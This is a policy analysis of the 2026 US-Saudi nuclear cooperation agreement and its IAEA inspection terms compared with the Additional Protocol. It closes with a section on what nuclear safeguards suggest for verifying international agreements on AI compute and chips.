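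Congress brought the Protocol into this process only indirectly. With each agreement the president must submit a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the conditions. Congress cannot begin its review without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) explains that section 1264 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020 bars the executive from submitting the statement for certain governments that have not concluded a Protocol. But the executive can waive this restriction without anyone's consent by sending Congress a report that gives its reasons. The Arms Control Association's guide therefore overstates the provision's effect when it says that it "essentially requires" the Protocol. The Trump administration sent its report on Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

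Congress was stricter about Saudi Arabia. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, it limited the use of Export-Import Bank funds for nuclear sales to the kingdom unless it met non-proliferation conditions. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing, but it did not pass. Rubio, now secretary of state, defends an agreement without either condition, and Markey is trying to block it.

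### Two demands, often confused

In nuclear diplomacy, the "gold standard" is a legal promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. News reports, including Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, also use the phrase for the Protocol, and members of Congress often mean both. The promise limits what a country may build, while the Protocol helps inspectors find what it has not declared. A country can accept the Protocol and still enrich uranium, as Japan does. It could also renounce enrichment without accepting the Protocol, but the IAEA would then have difficulty checking for a hidden plant.

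| Partner and date of agreement | Binding promise not to enrich or reprocess? | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990s | No | Not required, still not signed |
| India, 2008 | No | Narrow version, in force since 2014 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Yes | Required, in force since 2010 |
| Vietnam, 2014 | No, only a statement of intent | Already in force since 2012 |
| South Korea, 2015 | No, and the two governments may agree on enrichment below 20 percent | Already in force since 2004 |
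| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | No, and enrichment is possible after a joint study | Not required |

JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal* describes adopting the Protocol and promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel as standard features of earlier agreements with countries seeking nuclear power plants. That is roughly true of the Protocol, which most recent partners had already adopted, but only the Emirates and Taiwan have made the promise in binding form.

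### The Emirati agreement of 2009

The Emirates had announced in 2008 that they would not enrich or reprocess, so their agreement with the United States turned an existing policy into a legal duty. The United States may end cooperation if the Emirates acquire a plant for either purpose or engage in related activities on their territory. The agreement also barred American nuclear exports until the Emirates brought the Protocol into force, which they did in December 2010.

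The Emirates gave up little they wanted, since they had no enrichment programme and planned to buy their fuel abroad. They also had good reason to reassure their neighbours. They bought their four reactors at Barakah from South Korea, but the design included American technology, so the sale needed American cooperation. This let the United States influence the terms even though it was not the main seller.

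The Emirates also protected themselves in case a neighbour got a better deal. In an Agreed Minute attached to the agreement, the United States said the terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave other countries in the Middle East. If another country in the region gets better terms, the United States must consult the Emirates, at their request, about amending the agreement to match. The text quoted by the Congressional Research Service does not give the Emirates those terms automatically.

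Vietnam's agreement, signed in 2014, was looser. In its preamble, Vietnam states a non-binding intention to rely on the international market for nuclear fuel instead of acquiring sensitive technology. Saudi Arabia stated the same intention in a non-binding memorandum with the United States in 2008, but by 2019 its energy minister wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment. Such statements are therefore a poor guide to what a government will want ten years later.

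### What Saudi Arabia signed

American and Saudi officials discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade. The Obama administration sought an agreement in 2012 and the first Trump administration in 2018, but both efforts stalled over the same two American demands, which the second Trump administration dropped. In November 2025 it reported to Congress that Saudi Arabia would accept a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Protocol.

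Energy Secretary Chris Wright and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, finished signing both agreements on 22 July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls them the legal foundation for a partnership worth billions of dollars. The cooperation agreement lasts 30 years.

The agreement does not authorise enrichment immediately, but it sets out how the two governments could approve it later. President Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment. The governments will carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion, the chemical step before enrichment. They may then agree in writing to enrich uranium covered by the agreement, up to 5 percent at first and up to 20 percent after another study. Power reactors normally use uranium below 5 percent. Enriching to 20 percent takes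 most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a stock at that level would considerably shorten the time needed to make a bomb.

Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and operate in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia could also pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study came out against an American plant. The public text doesn't settle either point, but the details may be in two side letters that the administration has classified. In September, two Republican senators joined 16 Democrats in asking for the letters' release, saying they knew of no precedent for withholding such letters.

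### Saudi Arabia already had comprehensive safeguards

Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 2009, although Reuters reported in November that the country had "recently signed up" to one and the Arms Control Association's guide says it negotiated one in 2024. Its small quantities protocol ended in 2024.

The mistake may come from how officials described the change. In September 2023, Prince Abdulaziz said the kingdom would rescind the small quantities protocol and "move to the implementation" of comprehensive safeguards (Reuters, *Saudi Arabia says planning tougher IAEA oversight of its nuclear activities*). Grossi used similar language in December 2024, when he told Semafor that he expected the change by the end of the year (*Saudi Arabia on track to tighten nuclear oversight*).

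The date affects how much credit Saudi Arabia deserves. It gave up an exemption before the American deal but did not accept a new safeguards treaty, and it would have lost the exemption anyway once it loaded fuel into the small research reactor it was completing in Riyadh.

### What inspectors may do on a "covered site"

In October 2026 the two governments asked the IAEA to apply the bilateral safeguards agreement. The agency's Statute allows it to inspect under such an agreement if the parties request it. The Board approved the inspection text in November, diplomats told Reuters (Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*). Joint nuclear work could not begin without this approval.

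The text applies to "covered sites". Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place on one, and so must related research. Saudi Arabia has to give the IAEA a list of these sites and submit its declarations within 180 days, then update them every year, as under the Protocol. Much of the rest follows the Protocol too, but over a smaller area:

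| Subject | Model Protocol | US–Saudi text |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Every building on every nuclear site | Each building where joint nuclear work takes place |
| Uranium mines and ore plants | Declarations and access | Apparently nothing if Saudi Arabia works without the United States |
| Fuel-cycle research | Work without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls, anywhere in the country | Research at covered sites |
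| Manufacture of nuclear equipment | The scale of every listed operation | Operations related to the cooperation agreement |
| Trade | Exports of listed equipment to any country, and imports on request | Imports from the United States and exports of material under the agreement |
| Future plans | Ten years | Ten years |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
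| Access on a site | Anywhere, without prior suspicion | Anywhere on a covered site, to verify Saudi declarations or resolve a question about them |
| Access elsewhere | Some declared workshops and laboratories, and sampling at any location the IAEA specifies | No right of access |
| Environmental sampling | At nuclear sites and other locations, including undeclared ones | At covered sites |

On a covered site, inspectors would have nearly all the powers the Protocol provides. In September Grossi said that the agency's powers over sensitive activities would be "very, very similar" to those in a Protocol, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*. That is a fair description of the powers inspectors would have at an enrichment plant built with the United States. If Saudi Arabia used a building on that site for undeclared work, inspectors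 could ask to enter it on two hours' notice.

Grossi described the coverage more broadly when he told the Board in November that the IAEA would have access to "any sites" for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing in Saudi Arabia (Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA*). But the passages the Arms Control Association quotes limit the requirement to activities under the American agreement. A plant that Saudi Arabia built alone or with China would come under its ordinary safeguards agreement, but apparently not under the new text.

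If a Saudi firm made rotor tubes for a joint American-Saudi plant, the new text would require the government to report the scale of the firm's production, but it would not cover tubes made for a secret Saudi plant. The Protocol would require the government to declare the firm's workshop in both cases, even if the workshop had no uranium.

If a visit to a covered site does not resolve a question, the United States and Saudi Arabia must immediately consult the IAEA about how to resolve it. This might help, because Saudi Arabia would have to explain itself to its main supplier as well as to the inspectors. But a duty to consult is much weaker than a duty to let inspectors into a building, and the United States might not want to risk a valuable contract over ambiguous evidence. The IAEA could still request a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, but it would face the same difficulties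 that have made such requests rare.

The new text also won't allow the IAEA to reach the broader conclusion for Saudi Arabia, because inspectors will have too little access outside the covered sites.

### The case for the agreement

The administration's main argument is that Saudi Arabia has other potential suppliers. According to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, Rubio said in July that American firms were "not the only show in town" and that the United States had to adjust individual deals to that competition. By 2024 Saudi Arabia had approved Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies, but no American ones, to bid for its first two large reactors.

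This argument is persuasive for reactors. Egypt bought four from Russia without adopting the Protocol, and Saudi Arabia could do the same. Under an American agreement, the United States can at least require its consent before anyone enriches or reprocesses the material it supplies, and American engineers and officials will see more of the programme. A Russian sale would probably bring no extra inspections.

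This argument is less persuasive for enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines on enrichment technology also apply to Russia and China, and neither has supplied that technology to Saudi Arabia, although both have cooperated with the kingdom on other nuclear work. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia's state company also earns money by supplying fuel throughout a reactor's life, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel.

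The Saudi agreement could bring large commercial benefits, but they are uncertain. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that the agreement calls for AP1000 reactors, which would be worth tens of billions of dollars to the American manufacturer Westinghouse and its Canada-based owners. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to work with "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add companies from other countries to the list. The George W. Bush administration also expected reactor sales from its agreement with India, but no American company has sold a reactor there since 2008.

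The arrangement's most useful endorsement came from Grossi, who in November called it a "very satisfactory outcome" for this particular agreement. He acknowledged that the Protocol gives inspectors more access and said Saudi Arabia might adopt it in future. He has a practical reason to welcome the text, because it will give his inspectors more rights than they would have without it. Reuters notes that he was also running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States not to oppose him. His praise is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement can replace the Protocol. He did not claim that it could, and in September he had called the Protocol the "ideal setup".

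Defenders can also say that the United States had asked for the Protocol for years without getting it, and that continuing to insist might have left Saudi Arabia with a Chinese or Russian reactor under only ordinary safeguards. That could well have happened, but the United States gave up its best chance to ask for the Protocol. It could have offered reactors under the new inspection text and withheld any path to enrichment until the Protocol was in force. Saudi Arabia might have refused even that, but it would then have had to choose between American reactors now and an enrichment plant it did not yet have.

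### What critics fear

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible". He repeated the threat in 2023. In its assessment for Congress, the administration acknowledges these "concerning public statements" but weighs them against Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful use, which are also only statements. Saudi Arabia's policy openly depends on what Iran does, so inspectors need to be able to detect a change in that policy, and the Protocol would help them do so.

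No public evidence shows that Saudi Arabia has broken its obligations under the NPT. But it has denied reports that China helped it build a plant to process uranium ore, and according to the administration's assessment, it declined to comment on reports of another undeclared site, near al Uyaynah. If the Protocol were in force, the IAEA could investigate both cases, and Saudi Arabia could resolve them much more convincingly than with a denial. The new inspection text does not seem to cover either case.

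IAEA monitoring at covered sites could reveal misuse of an American-supplied plant, but it would not reveal a separate plant elsewhere, especially a small centrifuge plant, which is easier to hide than a reactor. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican who supports the Saudi agreement, was therefore too confident when he said that with the IAEA's monitoring "we would know if there were anything different going on" (ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026)).

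A joint enrichment plant could make the undeclared sites harder to deal with. Even if the centrifuges stayed inside a black box, Saudi engineers and regulators might learn enough to help with a secret programme, because the regulator would need some information about the plant and the joint study might also spread knowledge. A government that broke with the United States could also try to seize the plant. Saudi Arabia's economic reasons for enriching are weak too. It says it wants to use its own uranium, but a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described known Saudi deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

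The agreement may also weaken American demands on Iran. In June 2026 the United States criticised Iran for not applying the Protocol, and a month later signed an agreement that did not require Saudi Arabia to adopt it. The cases differ because Iran hid nuclear work for years and the IAEA's Board has found it in non-compliance. But Iran has long objected to special restrictions, and its negotiators can now point to a neighbour that has threatened to build a bomb and may still receive enrichment technology without the Protocol.

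The Saudi agreement could also weaken the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules on enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's public assessment does not discuss the group's condition that a buyer should have the Protocol. The guideline allows a temporary alternative "pending" a Protocol, but Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one. The administration might still claim that the Saudi text qualifies, since it involves the IAEA and has the Board's approval.

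### The agreement in Congress

Trump sent the Saudi agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

As of 4 December, the Senate had not voted on the resolution disapproving the agreement. Congressional aides expected a close result because the resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate and some Republicans had doubts about the agreement. One, John Kennedy of Louisiana, asked why the United States would stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon and encourage another. The House would also have to pass the resolution, and Trump could veto it. Congress has never passed a resolution disapproving civil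 nuclear cooperation, according to Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. Unless both houses act, the agreement can take effect after 14 December.

It may not do so immediately. Merkley said the two governments had still not exchanged some of the necessary documents. Trump, who dropped the demand about inspections, has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement doesn't mention this condition. Saudi Arabia says it will recognise Israel only if Israel accepts a path to Palestinian statehood.

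Democrats will control both houses from January, and Merkley and Markey have promised to seek further restrictions. Congress could pass a separate law blocking export licences until Saudi Arabia adopts the Protocol, much as it set non-proliferation conditions on exports to China. Trump could veto that law too, but that would be harder if Congress included it in an annual defence act. If the law took effect, Saudi Arabia would have to adopt the Protocol to receive a reactor, even though its agreement does not require it.

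### The Emirates and other possible buyers

The Emirates now have grounds to ask for the consultations promised in 2009, but they do not appear to have done so publicly by early December. Any consultations would probably be about enrichment, because Saudi Arabia may get it while the Emirates risk losing American cooperation if they try. The Emirates' Protocol is less likely to be affected, because it is an agreement with the IAEA and amending the American agreement would not end it. The Emirates have also continued to call it indispensable.

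South Korea is already seeking more freedom to enrich. Trump dropped American opposition to this in November 2025, before the Saudi agreement was complete, and the United States and South Korea are negotiating the scope of a programme that would not use American technology. South Korea has had the Protocol for over twenty years, so inspectors would be much better equipped to look for undeclared work there than in Saudi Arabia.

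The Saudi precedent matters most for countries that have not adopted the Protocol. The administration wants to conclude 20 nuclear business deals, according to PBS, and most possible partners already have the Protocol. Malaysia is an exception, having signed it in 2005 but never ratified it. In July 2025 Malaysia signed a memorandum on civil nuclear cooperation with the United States, a common step towards a 123 agreement, and it can now ask for the Saudi terms. The United States could reasonably refuse, since Malaysia has already signed the Protocol and has no established policy against ratifying it, but American negotiators would have to be willing to insist on ratification.

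## What does this record suggest for the inspection of AI development?

Researchers who want governments to be able to check each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI) often use nuclear safeguards as a model. The history of the Additional Protocol is relevant mainly to one part of their plans, the search for work that a government has not declared. It also shows how governments behave when they are free to refuse that search.

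### What researchers propose

Companies create the most capable AI systems in "training runs", in which many thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that these chips are easier to control than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, because they are physical objects. Large numbers of chips also need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

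Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an early version of such a system. Under a hypothetical treaty, each state would tell an international organisation the location and unique identifier of each of its most advanced AI chips, and the location of the machines that make them. These chips would have to stay in declared factories, storage sites and data centres, except for short periods in transit. Inspectors would check the declared chips, much as they check nuclear material under ordinary safeguards, and look for large numbers of undeclared chips elsewhere, much as they look for undeclared nuclear activity under the Protocol.

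The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as an extreme danger, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would let governments and companies keep making and using chips, but inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. The drafters think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough for the harder check to matter much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the check becomes more important as AI systems do more research.

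A list of chips does not show what anyone is computing with them. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check this without giving away the code or data:

1. While the data centre works, its hardware produces "cryptographic commitments", short strings that fix the contents of a file without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the real files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
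3. The commitments prove that these are the files the operator actually used.
4. Agreed programs test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Inspectors would still have to examine the hardware and then monitor it, in case someone had added wiring to bypass the system. Some leading chips already have the features this scheme needs. The alternative is to attach special devices to a data centre's network. These might take only months to develop and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years. The report concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change that if governments wanted it.

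*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of buildings as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The checks that would best expose deliberate cheating, such as destructive tests on sample chips combined with continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore combines more than 20 methods into six layers, on the principle that a system is only as strong as its weakest part.

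The main obstacle to inspecting AI development is that no one has the authority to demand access. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. Krawec rates a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware as hardly feasible at present, because it would need an international body with the power to require it. She thinks a public database of company announcements, research papers and shipping records is much more practical, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

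### Where things stand in late 2026

No treaty gives international inspectors access to AI data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. In November Canada joined a looser, French-led declaration. It commits governments and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, to share more information and set up early warning systems, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The declaration is not binding, and a Canadian law professor said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

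The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel was not yet operating in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026; "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Many states that joined the Protocol likewise had to change their laws before they could declare what private firms were doing.

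Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain how either country could check this. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work, so the two leaders have started with one of the hardest cases for an inspector.

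On 29 September, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators may well learn more than a visiting inspector would. But a foreign government would have to trust people whom an American company had let in, and China is unlikely to do that.

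Research on verifying AI commitments is some way ahead of diplomacy. On 24 November, Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how China and the United States might verify each other's AI commitments (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

### Voluntary access misses some of the states that matter most

The Protocol covers 140 states, but not Argentina, Brazil or Iran, which all have enrichment programmes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, concludes that the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections because the Protocol is voluntary.

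The Protocol's voluntary status goes back to its drafting. According to NTI, when the Board negotiated the model text in 1996 and 1997, some participants said they regarded joining as voluntary, and both directors general of the period, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, agreed. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, by 2012 a considerable number of the states that had joined wanted to make the Protocol mandatory, but many other NPT parties did not. It seems fairly safe to infer that an AI agreement should include access to undeclared sites from the beginning, because adding it later would require the consent of the governments with the most reason to refuse.

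Insisting on compulsory inspections could also prevent any agreement. If the Board had tried to make the Protocol compulsory in 1997, there might be no Protocol, and inspectors would lack the wider access they now have in 140 countries. This danger is greater with AI. An agreement without the United States or China would be worth little, so either could demand weaker inspections as a condition of joining.

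### Agreeing in advance what inspectors may see

Brazil and the IAEA settled their dispute at Resende by letting inspectors see the pipes but not the centrifuges. AI companies similarly worry about exposing their code and their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how an AI behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Governments will worry even more about exposing military and intelligence work.

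Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some agreements. One simple and cheap step they recommend is for governments to avoid putting AI data centres next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. This would help avoid the problem in Brazil, where the navy has a stake in every inspection of the civilian centrifuges.

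The Resende dispute also suggests, though this is an inference, that states and inspectors should settle the rules on access before a plant starts up, when neither side has much to lose by compromising. But the Resende compromise may be hard to repeat for AI. Inspectors there needed to see different equipment from the equipment Brazil wanted to hide, so a panel could separate the two. In a data centre, the code and data that would prove a violation are often the same secrets the developer wants to protect. A panel cannot solve that problem, so inspectors would depend on cryptographic methods that nobody has yet tried on this scale.

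Governments can also choose a rule that needs less access. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only over how many inspections a year each country would accept on its territory. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only the tests they could detect from outside, leaving underground testing legal. An AI agreement might begin with limits that governments can check using satellites, electricity records and chip sales, even if these limits don't cover some dangerous work.

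### Who would have to accept the most inspection?

Brazil and other holdouts object that the nuclear-weapon states have lighter versions of the Protocol. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafters raise the same problem, writing that lighter monitoring of sensitive sites would make an AI treaty easier to accept but could also damage it if other countries thought the arrangement unfair.

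A treaty on the largest data centres might start out fairer than the NPT, since most of the inspections would take place in the United States, and the most powerful country would carry the heaviest burden. That would weaken the holdouts' argument that inspections are unfair, which is one of their best, but it would also make American consent harder to obtain. Exempting military data centres would make consent easier but revive the complaint of unfairness, particularly if armed forces used the same chips as everyone else.

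Countries with few chips could also object that limiting new training runs would preserve the lead of companies that already had the best models, much as the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. This objection is an inference from the nuclear case. Cheap access to AI services might answer it, as help with nuclear power was meant to do under the NPT. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses an earlier proposal to model access to AI on the treaty's conditional access to peaceful technology. But many developing countries think the nuclear powers never kept their side of the NPT bargain, so they would probably want firmer promises on AI.

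### When the bargain ends

Iran applied the Protocol twice as part of a larger deal and stopped both times when the deal broke down. It would be risky to make AI inspection depend on something unrelated, such as tariffs. The early American-Chinese talks have dealt with AI and trade together. The leaders' earlier meetings this year produced agreements to communicate better about AI risks and to extend a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There is no sign that one agreement formally depends on the other, but a collapse of the truce could easily damage cooperation on AI as well.

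An interruption in inspections would also soon make the inspectors' inventory of chips nearly useless. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country expanded at that rate and shut inspectors out for one year, the chips it added that year would have more than twice the computing power of all those the inspectors had counted.

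Temporary access could still be worthwhile. Inspectors could keep signed records of past AI training runs, as the IAEA kept its swipe samples from Iran. Those records would show whether a government had kept its word until it left, but not what it did afterward.

### Chips as a condition of supply

Nuclear suppliers never agreed to make the Protocol a general condition of trade, and they exempted India from an older condition. Making inspection a condition of sale at first looks more promising for AI chips, because they have so few suppliers. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. If the United States and Taiwan required buyers to accept inspection, a government that refused would have trouble finding good chips elsewhere.

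This would work least well on China. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips and tightened the rules again in November 2026, including those on renting computing power abroad. A supplier that has already stopped selling can offer to resume sales, but it can't threaten to stop them. Bessent said that China was ordering few of even the Nvidia chips it could license, because it wanted to build its own. Brazil reacted to foreign restrictions on nuclear technology in the same way. China is still far behind, though. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

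Smuggling weakens the suppliers' position further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the computing power there. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A condition on chip sales could have more effect in countries that neither make chips nor have a rival supplier to turn to. One group that might adopt such a condition is the United States and the nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the Emirates, that joined it in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November. Taiwan did not sign. As VOA describes it, the declaration deals with smuggling, theft and economic pressure and does not call for buyers to accept inspectors.

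Export controls delayed several nuclear programmes but did not stop India or Pakistan. Some in Washington would still see no need for inspections of AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that the United States might not need an international agreement if strong export controls and very good security kept it ahead. Suppliers of nuclear technology hoped for something similar in the 1970s.

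### Starting without a treaty or an inspectorate

When the Board approved the model Protocol in 1997, nearly every state had joined the NPT, and the IAEA had decades of experience and a staff of trained inspectors. Refusing an AI agreement would have much more serious consequences than refusing the Protocol, because the state would have no inspections at all, whereas states that refused the Protocol still had ordinary safeguards.

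The first AI inspectors may work for the countries that sign an agreement rather than for an international body. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Under two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and institutions did the inspecting in the other 5 percent. Under treaties with more members, institutions did the inspecting in 47 percent of cases. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably start with American and Chinese inspectors, much as American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories from 1988. The three researchers want a new international organisation, however, because dozens of countries could hardly all inspect each other.

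An AI inspection organisation would have difficulty recruiting inspectors. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between 500,000 and 3 million. Companies could hire away the best inspectors. The organisation might borrow staff from industry, as ABACC does, but those inspectors would then have to judge their own employers or their employers' competitors.

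More encouragingly for such a body, the Protocol has made it easier to inspect suspect sites. A request for complementary access is routine, so it is less of an accusation than a request for a special inspection. Baker notes that the political bar is lower under the Protocol and that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let unusual readings from power grids or chip records trigger an inspection automatically, because governments rarely accuse a state that has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would be more useful for AI, where the suspect might be the United States or China itself, but it would also be harder to get those two countries to accept it.

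### Most of the computing is in two countries

The Protocol needs broad membership because a small centrifuge plant could be almost anywhere. The largest AI systems need far more equipment, and most of that is in two countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Combining the two gives a rough picture:

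| Location | Share of AI computing | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent | 12.3 million |
| China | 10 percent | 1.7 million |
| All other countries | 18 percent | 3.1 million |

The two sources count over slightly different periods, so the last column gives only a rough sense of scale. The Chinese figure is consistent with Epoch AI's separate work on smuggling, which implies a total of about 2 million.

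An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover 82 percent of the world's AI computing power. Concentrated ownership is even more helpful to inspectors. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent early in 2024, and each could declare its chips in many countries at once.

Universal membership would matter less than it does for the Protocol, but the other 18 percent still amounts to about thirty clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A company that disliked inspection could move its work to a country outside the agreement. Chinese firms already rent computing power in foreign data centres, which is one reason for the latest American restrictions. Inspectors would need access wherever large numbers of chips went, so the list of essential members would grow.

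Smaller sites will also become more important if companies learn to train powerful models with fewer chips or to spread the work over several buildings. Harack and colleagues assume both will happen. A rule that covered only the largest data centres in two countries might then seem adequate for a few years and then fail even if everyone complied with it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. It expects that they could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre. The paper argues that hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but can't be ruled out completely.

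### The case against the nuclear comparison

Krawec notes that people often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable. They have good reasons. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the IAEA's authority rests on such measurements and that no equivalent exists for AI capabilities. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's committees and procedures would lack the evidence that makes them useful.

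Chips are a poor substitute for uranium as something to inspect, because nearly everything people do with them is legal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the same cluster trains medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector would have to decide whether a capability was dangerous, and experts disagree about that even when a company gives them full access. Inspection methods would also go out of date quickly because AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work.

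Accounting also fails to detect copied software. If a state diverts ten kilograms of plutonium, its store is ten kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the inventory unchanged. A government could accept every inspection at home and still run a stolen or published model at an undeclared site. Some of the research that improves AI needs few chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such research appears harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties restricted. The paper suggests interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and reading published research closely. These measures are useful but would not reliably find a small, careful team.

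The objection is strongest where the Protocol has been most successful, in detecting past undeclared work. In Iran, inspectors' swipe samples contained uranium many years after the suspected work. A computation leaves no comparable trace once the operator has wiped the disks and moved the chips. Inspectors who reached an undeclared data centre late might find an empty building with a large power supply.

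Supporters can answer some of this. Inspectors do not have to measure how dangerous a model is if the treaty limits the amount of computing that goes into it, and the commitments that Harack and colleagues propose would create a record that computing does not leave naturally. But the hardware must make that record during the work, so it helps only at sites that inspectors already know about. AI inspection would have to rely much more than the Protocol does on tracking chips from the factory and monitoring them continuously, and much less on searching for traces afterwards.

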